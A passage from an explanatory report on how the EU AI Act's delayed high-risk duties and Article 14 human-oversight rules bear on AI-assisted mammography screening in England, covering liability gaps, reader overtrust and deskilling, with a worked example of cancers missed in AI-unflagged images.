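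These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which normally include medical devices such as mammography software. The Act does not bind an English service reading English women's mammograms, though a vendor that sells in both England and the EU will probably build one product that complies with the Act.

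Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, its autonomy and how people use it. It does not expressly require a person to read every image, so it leaves open whether a service may let AI alone read some of them. Gitau also points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible when a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation from a developer's overconfident model in a hospital with too few safeguards.

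A service could satisfy the wording with a button that lets readers overrule the AI, even if they lack the time to search an unmarked image or the skill to see what the AI missed. Gitau adds the risk of lost skill, discussed earlier, and recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy, explicit confirmation before an AI recommendation enters the record, and audits of error patterns. In the worked example, advised readers may overrule the AI on all 94,520 unflagged images, but if they came to trust it completely, they would catch none of the 90 cancers in those images.
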